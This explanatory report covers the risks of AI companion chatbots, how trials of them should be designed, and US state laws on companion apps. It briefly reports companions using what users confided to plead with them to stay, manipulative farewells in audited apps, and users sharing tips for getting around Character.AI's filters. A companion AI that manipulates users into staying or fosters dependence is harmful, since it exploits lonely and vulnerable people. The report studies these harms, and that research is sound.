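Some risks are common to any online service. The company might use the conversations for advertising, or somebody might steal them. According to Bernard and Hendrix, a mother and her two children sued OpenAI in October 2026 over its collection of children's data, and the states that sued the company that month made similar complaints. Character.AI, which is in bankruptcy, is trying to sell or license substantially all of its assets, so its users have good reason to ask who will hold their conversations afterwards.

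Responsiveness adds a further risk because a companion can use what a user has confided to shape its next reply. If a user has admitted to a fear of being abandoned, the companion could mention that fear when pleading with them to stay. In the Jessie experiment, everyone in a group got the same message, so the results may understate the effect of a personal appeal. But there is very little evidence that this has harmed anyone. The same knowledge lets a companion ask after a user's sick mother or remember which subjects upset them, and many users would be sorry to lose that.

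### When a reply protects someone

Unlike a fictional character, a companion can detect that a user is suicidal, suggest calling a friend or refuse a dangerous request, even when nobody else is awake. The most important evidence for this benefit comes from the 3% of Replika users who said the app had helped to prevent their suicide. This evidence is self-reported, but so is the evidence for many of the harms. The audits that found poor crisis replies don't contradict these users' accounts, since the same app could help one user and fail another.

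Some evidence also suggests that companions can support contact with people. In the six-week trial of a wellness companion, students who used it felt more connected to their university than students who received nothing. In the survey of American teenagers, 18% had used companions to practise social interactions. One Reddit user in the study by Kieserman and colleagues replayed situations with a companion that had previously triggered mental health episodes, and considered this an important part of recovering. A silent character would have been less useful because the user was practising how to react to what someone else did.

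Flourish produced no manipulative farewells in 200 replies, which shows that a companion app can let people leave without manipulating them. The app belongs to a public benefit corporation and, unlike the other five apps, sold no premium extras at the time of the audit. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the lack of manipulation to its focus on wellness. That is plausible, but with only one such app we can't separate the effect of its purpose from the effects of its business model or its developers' instructions.

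Refusals can also do harm. Character.AI users exchanged tips for getting around its filters, and Kieserman and colleagues warn that tighter limits could send people to less regulated sites. That is a reason to be careful about restricting adults, but a poor argument for allowing sexual role-play with children. In a crisis, a blunt refusal could feel like rejection, as it did when Replika's companions began turning their users down. A reply that continues the conversation, declines to endorse suicide and helps the person reach someone who can come to them is probably better than either agreeing or ending the conversation. To find out which replies keep people safest, researchers would need very large trials that record every crisis, including those that happen after a participant stops answering.

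## What trials of companion products should measure

A trial can only detect the harms it measures, and trials of chatbots have mostly measured loneliness and well-being over a few weeks. Research on fans suggests that trials should also measure effects on money and schoolwork, and what happens after the companion is gone. The choice of outcome can change a trial's conclusion. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm models improved people's mood after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than cold ones did, but made no detectable difference to their health after a month.

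Large trials should measure at least eight outcomes. They should also record how attached people are, without counting attachment as a harm. *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025) provides a scale for this.

| Outcome | Instrument | What it asks or records | Developed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale | How often people feel isolated, left out or close to nobody | Students |
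| In-person contact | Lubben Social Network Scale and a time diary | How many relatives and friends people can turn to; whom they spent the day with | Older adults (Lubben scale) |
| Emotional dependence | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, reworded, and a short interview | Absorption and problematic use; failed attempts to cut down | ChatGPT users |
| Functioning at work or school | Work and Social Adjustment Scale | Difficulties with work, home, leisure and relationships | Psychiatric patients |
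| Distress on withdrawal | Daily ratings and the PHQ-4 | Sadness and longing; anxiety and low mood | Medical patients (PHQ-4) |
| Spending | Payment records and questions from the Problem Gambling Severity Index | Amounts paid; whether people spent more than they could afford | Adults who gamble |
| Expectations of human partners | Romantic Beliefs Scale | Belief in ideas such as one true love | Students |
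| Serious adverse events | Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and a log of deaths and hospital stays | Suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts | People at risk of suicide |
| Attachment (not a harm) | Machine companionship scale | How people experience the bond | Users of AI companions |

Of these instruments, only the machine companionship scale comes from a validation study of AI companions. The ChatGPT scale concerns a general assistant, and the others predate today's chatbots. Before a large trial, researchers should ask a few dozen companion users to explain their answers aloud, because a familiar question can mean something different to them.

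### Loneliness and time with people

Many people hope a companion will relieve their loneliness, and trials disagree about whether the relief lasts. Guingrich and Graziano used the 20-statement version of the UCLA loneliness scale, which includes "I am no longer close to anyone." A woman who feels close to her Replika could reject that statement even if she hadn't seen a friend for a month. The eight-statement version has the same problem, since anyone with a companion app could agree that they can find companionship when they want it.

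Participants may count the companion as company when they answer questions about loneliness. Their answers can still measure how they feel, but a lower loneliness score doesn't show that they have more human company. Researchers could ask participants afterwards whether they were thinking of people, the companion or both. They should also measure in-person contact separately, because the displacement hypothesis predicts that it will fall and one survey found a small link in that direction.

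The Lubben scale measures how many relatives and friends a person hears from at least once a month, can talk to about private matters and could call on for help. It is short, but a student who went from seeing three friends four evenings a week to seeing them once a week would get the same score. Trials that use it also need to tell participants to count only humans.

A time diary, in which participants write down what they did the day before and who was with them, would detect the student's change. It is more precise than the single question Zhang and colleagues used. Diaries are tedious, so one weekday and one weekend day a month may be all that most people will tolerate. Participants should also record whom they were talking to, because otherwise an evening spent beside a husband while chatting to a companion AI will count as time together.

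### Telling dependence from affection

Trials should measure emotional dependence because some users describe spending whole days with a companion and being unable to stop. Dependence is hard to measure because it is easy to write questions that measure affection instead. The scale in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) includes questions on "relationship dependency" about whether the AI helps people feel less alone when they need to talk and whether it makes socialising more interesting, both of which are benefits. A trial that used this scale alongside the UCLA Loneliness Scale could record the same relief from loneliness as both a benefit and a harm.

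*Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) includes a set of questions on emotional dependence, one of which asks whether people regard the AI as an emotional companion. Most people who chose an AI as a companion would say yes. The question may be reasonable in a study of how people bond with AI, but researchers shouldn't use the score as a measure of harm.

A simple way to check a dependence scale is to replace "the AI" with "my best friend" or "my dog" and give it to people who are happy with their friend or dog. If many of them score as dependent, the scale is mostly measuring affection.

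Existing scales may also miss people who consider themselves dependent. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general chatbots at least once a week. The 74 who agreed that they were dependent on AI didn't, as a group, score as dependent on existing measures.

However, this doesn't show that the scales miss emotional dependence. The participants understood dependence mainly as using chatbots constantly, saving effort and handing over tasks. Those who felt dependent typically answered 2 on a five-point scale when asked whether they used chatbots to manage their feelings. A student who can't write an essay without ChatGPT has a different problem from one who can't get through an evening without it, so trials should measure practical and emotional reliance separately.

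A trial also needs to establish whether the reliance is hard to reduce and does harm. An interviewer who doesn't know which group participants are in could ask whether they have tried to cut down and what problems their use has caused. To save money, researchers could interview everyone with a high questionnaire score and a random sample of the rest. The random sample would let them estimate how many people the questionnaire misses.

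Attachment is still worth recording, because researchers can then test whether it leads to dependence. Kirk and colleagues' option to say goodbye is easy to add to a questionnaire. The odds that someone said goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. People who said goodbye had also rated their sadness at the end of conversations much higher than those who didn't (66 against 36 out of 100).

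### Work, money and human partners

Trials should measure functioning because people can neglect school or work without being unhappy about it, like the forum poster who got nothing done while daydreaming about a cartoon character. The Work and Social Adjustment Scale, which has five questions each scored from 0 to 8, normally measures how much a named problem interferes with a person's life. Contented users may not think they have a problem, so researchers should ask every group about difficulties in general, without mentioning the companion. Attendance records and missed deadlines would be a useful check on their answers.

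Trials should measure spending because a small group of fans pays far more than the rest. Paying for every participant's subscription can easily hide this difference. Researchers could instead give all participants the same amount of cash to spend in the app or keep. They should report how many people spent heavily as well as average spending. Payment records from one app miss purchases elsewhere and don't show whether people could afford what they bought. Adding the gambling index's question about spending more than one could afford would help, but researchers would have to validate it again after changing the wording from bets to app purchases.

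Expectations of human partners are worth measuring because, in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, an affirming chatbot left people slightly less satisfied with human contact. The Romantic Beliefs Scale measures belief in ideals such as finding one true love, but it is a weak measure of whether someone has lost patience with a partner who is tired or disagrees, and a higher score isn't necessarily a harm.

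Ibrahim and colleagues' questions about satisfaction and effort come closer to measuring the feared harm. Researchers could also ask a partner or close friend whether the participant has become harder to get along with.

Trials should measure distress after access ends separately, because users often mourn a companion they have lost. The PHQ-4 measures how often in the past two weeks a person has felt nervous, worried, down or uninterested in things. Since it covers two weeks, it can't show whether distress lasted two days or ten. Daily ratings of sadness, longing and sleep would show this, and participants should start them before access ends. Sadness alone isn't evidence of dependence, because people also feel sad when a good holiday ends.

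### Choosing a comparison group

Comparing people who use a companion with people who carry on as usual shows whether the companion leaves users better off, which is what most buyers want to know. However, people who are given an app may report feeling better because they expect to. Giving the comparison group a non-social app, such as the word games in Guingrich and Graziano's trial, reduces this problem because both groups then have a daily routine.

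A human peer is a good comparison when one is realistically available, but not for people who would have no company without the companion product.

The fourth option is a character who doesn't reply. Trials have rarely used one, but it would provide the most direct test of transfer. Researchers could run it as follows:

1. They create one character, with a name, face, voice, history and manner.
2. The first group talks to this character for 15 minutes a day, and a language model answers what each person writes.
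3. The second group spends the same time reading or hearing messages from the character, then writes down their thoughts. The same model has written the messages in advance, and everyone gets the same ones.
4. The third group only reads or hears the messages, for the same amount of time.

The difference between the first two groups estimates the effect of responsiveness, because both have the same character and both write. The difference between the second and third estimates the effect of writing alone. If the first two groups become equally attached and equally dependent, findings about fictional characters probably transfer well. If dependence appears only when the character replies, those findings would not predict it well.

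In the version without replies, the character's messages should be written as letters or diary entries. If they looked like a chat, participants would expect answers, and the character would seem rude. This version may also be duller, so more people might quit. Describing the study to everyone as time spent with a character, and offering each group the other version afterwards, could reduce the difference in dropout.

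### Testing reminders that the companion is AI

Research on fictophilia predicts that reminding people a companion isn't real won't prevent attachment among those who already know it. Several American states now require such reminders, but their rules differ. Washington's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires one at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, or every hour for children (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*).

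Trials of three-hour reminders have to let people talk for as long as they like, and include some who talk for hours, because a participant who chats for ten minutes a day would never see one. Researchers could randomly assign users to a notice at the start only, one every three hours or one every hour. They could include a group with no reminders only in places where the law doesn't require them.

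For minors, Oregon's law combines a reminder that the companion is AI with a suggestion to take a break. If use fell, nobody could tell which message had worked. A trial could separate their effects by giving one group the reminder, another the suggestion, a third both and a fourth neither.

Researchers should ask participants at the start whether they believe that a human is typing or that the system loves them, and analyse those who do separately from those who don't. They should measure distress as well as attachment, since a reminder could upset someone without weakening their attachment. Comparing users in Washington with those elsewhere, before and after January, would be cheaper but less convincing, because other parts of the law take effect on the same day.

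### Length, follow-up and subgroups

Three months of access seems a reasonable minimum for a trial. Most trials have lasted between two and six weeks, which is long enough for novelty to fade but probably too short for friendships to weaken. Researchers should measure the main outcomes every month during access, then one week, one month, three months and six months after it ends. The one-week measurement would capture immediate distress, and the later ones would show whether people recover, return to old friends or find another companion.

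Long follow-up is difficult because many participants drop out, as they did from Zhang and colleagues' survey. Paying people to complete surveys whether or not they still use the companion would help, as would collecting a second contact address at the start. Researchers should keep surveying people who quit the app, since quitting may result from harm or from recovery.

A trial should include people who already use companions as well as newcomers. Other subgroups worth specifying in advance are people with few human contacts, people who want a romantic partner and don't have one, and people who use the companion mainly for interactive fiction. Testing dozens of subgroups afterwards would almost certainly turn up differences due to chance. The trial should also measure loneliness at baseline, if only to test the prediction that it's a poor way to identify users at risk.

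### How many participants

For a comparison of two equally large groups, the usual formula is:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The numerator is 15.68. For a difference of 0.2, each group needs 15.68 / 0.04 = 392 people. For 0.1, each needs 15.68 / 0.01 = 1,568, because halving the difference quadruples the number required.

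These are the numbers of people who must finish the trial. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 89% of participants completed the four weeks. At that rate, a group has to start with 441 people for 392 to finish. If only 37% stayed, as in Zhang and colleagues' survey, it would have to start with about 1,060. Recruiting more people doesn't correct the bias that arises when unhappy users are the ones who leave.

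Kirk and colleagues started with 394 to 402 people at each warmth setting, but only about 364 per setting finished. By this formula, that is slightly too few to detect a difference of 0.2 between two settings. Much smaller average differences can matter if they hide serious harm to a few people, and detecting a difference of 0.05 would take 6,272 people per group.

Adjusting for participants' starting scores can reduce these numbers, by about half if starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.7. But detecting a difference of 0.2 in a companion's effect between two equally large subgroups, such as people with and without a partner, takes about four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of 0.2.

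Measuring eight outcomes also raises the risk of a false positive. If the companion affected none of them and they were unrelated to one another, a trial would still have a 34% chance of at least one false positive. Researchers should therefore name one main outcome before they begin. Loneliness would suit a trial of newcomers, and emotional dependence would suit a trial of people who already use companions heavily.

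### Harms too rare for a trial

Even a large trial may include no suicide attempts or psychotic episodes, but that would not rule out a rate high enough to affect thousands of people. By the rule of three, if none of n people has an event, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n. For 1,000 users, that is 0.3%. Do and colleagues cite a figure of 3.5 million daily visitors to Character.AI in 2024, and 0.3% of them would be 10,500 people.

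Kirk and colleagues gave participants a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. People pressed it only for technical problems. This is good news, but someone in a crisis may not press a button, and the trial limited everyone to short conversations. Researchers also need to ask participants directly about suicidal thoughts and behavior. They can use the Columbia scale, which covers wishes to be dead, plans and attempts, but a trained person must be available to respond to the answers. If a participant stops replying, researchers could contact a relative or check health records, provided the participant has consented.

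Serious events also happen to people who don't use chatbots, so trials have to count them in every group. Suppose a companion doubled the rate of suicide attempts from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. A trial would need roughly 23,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Excluding people with a history of suicidal thoughts would make the trial safer but leave out many of the people most at risk.

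Rare harms therefore need monitoring after release. A company could introduce a new feature to randomly chosen users first and compare them with those still waiting. These groups would be far larger than any university can recruit. The company should give independent researchers the number of users, the number of crises and what the companion replied. Chat logs alone would not show harm that happened after a user closed the app.

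### Ending access and enrolling teenagers

A trial that gives people a companion and then removes it may cause the grief it is meant to measure. Researchers should tell participants the end date before the trial starts and remind them as it approaches. Kirk and colleagues ended their trial by explaining its purpose and giving all participants information about relationships with AI. Do and colleagues cite a study of the closure of Moxie, a children's companion robot. That study recommended clear communication, emotional closure and ways to preserve continuity.

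Researchers could let participants save their conversations or keep the companion after the trial. If participants keep it, the trial can't measure the effects of permanent loss, but a two-week pause with a fixed return date would still show some effects of withdrawal. Researchers could also randomly assign participants to different endings, such as a final conversation or a gradual reduction in contact, provided each seems humane.

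Asking existing users to stop requires more care, because some say a companion has kept them alive. Participants should not lose money for resuming use in a crisis. An independent committee should review serious events in each group during the trial and be able to stop it early.

Results from adults may not apply to teenagers, but it would be difficult to defend assigning a 14-year-old who has never used a companion to start a romance with one. A better trial would recruit teenagers who already use chatbots and test changes meant to make the chatbots safer, such as turning off memory or notifications. Both the teenager and a parent should consent. The researchers should also explain when they would break confidentiality, since a teenager who expects a parent to read everything will reveal little.

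Removing access may also cause harm. Do and colleagues cite research in which some users found Character.AI's ban on under-18s highly distressing. When a company or a law imposes a ban, researchers could track the affected teenagers over time without having caused the loss of access themselves.

### What operators already have to report

California's first companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. From 1 July 2027, it requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and what procedures they have for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports.

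These counts will be hard to interpret. The law limits the report to listed items, which don't include the number of users, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. More referrals could mean more users, more distress or better detection. The law also requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts but, as Daily Journal notes, gives no guidance on which to use, so two companies' figures may not be comparable.

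Similar requirements take effect in Oregon and Washington on 1 January 2027. According to Gluck, Oregon's operators must publish an annual report with the number of referrals, while Washington's must disclose the number on their websites and in their apps. None of these counts measures whether a referral helped.

California's second law, SB 1119 (Adam's Law), goes further for children. From July 2027, operators that admit children must assess risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The assessment covers physical, financial and severe psychological harm, invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. Operators must also submit to independent audits. A trial could supply much of the evidence for this assessment. But loneliness and reduced contact with friends may not count as severe psychological harm, so companies could comply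 without measuring either.

News reports differ on what operators must do when a child is in danger. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that operators will have to alert parents. Eichen and Leong report that operators can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. If they are right, audits should record which option the operator chose and what happened next.

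New York has focused on banning features. Its earlier rules require reminders every three hours during long conversations, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). A law signed on 28 October 2026 prohibits chatbots from building emotional dependency in under-18s, among other things. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that it also creates a public website for complaints. Complaints can reveal a new kind of harm quickly, but they can't show how common it is, because most people who are harmed won't complain.

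The ban makes the difference between affection and dependence a legal question as well as a scientific one. Gluck told LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, that it is "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If enforcers relied on a scale that counts feeling less alone as dependency, they could penalise a chatbot for comforting a lonely child. But they might act too late if they waited for proof of impaired schoolwork or failed attempts to stop.

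Regulators could make these reports more useful by asking for the number of users, the hours they spend and the results of any trials. The California Legislature's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, described a process for giving qualified researchers anonymised and combined audit data. This data would be especially useful if it covered users after they left the app, since a company's own figures usually don't.
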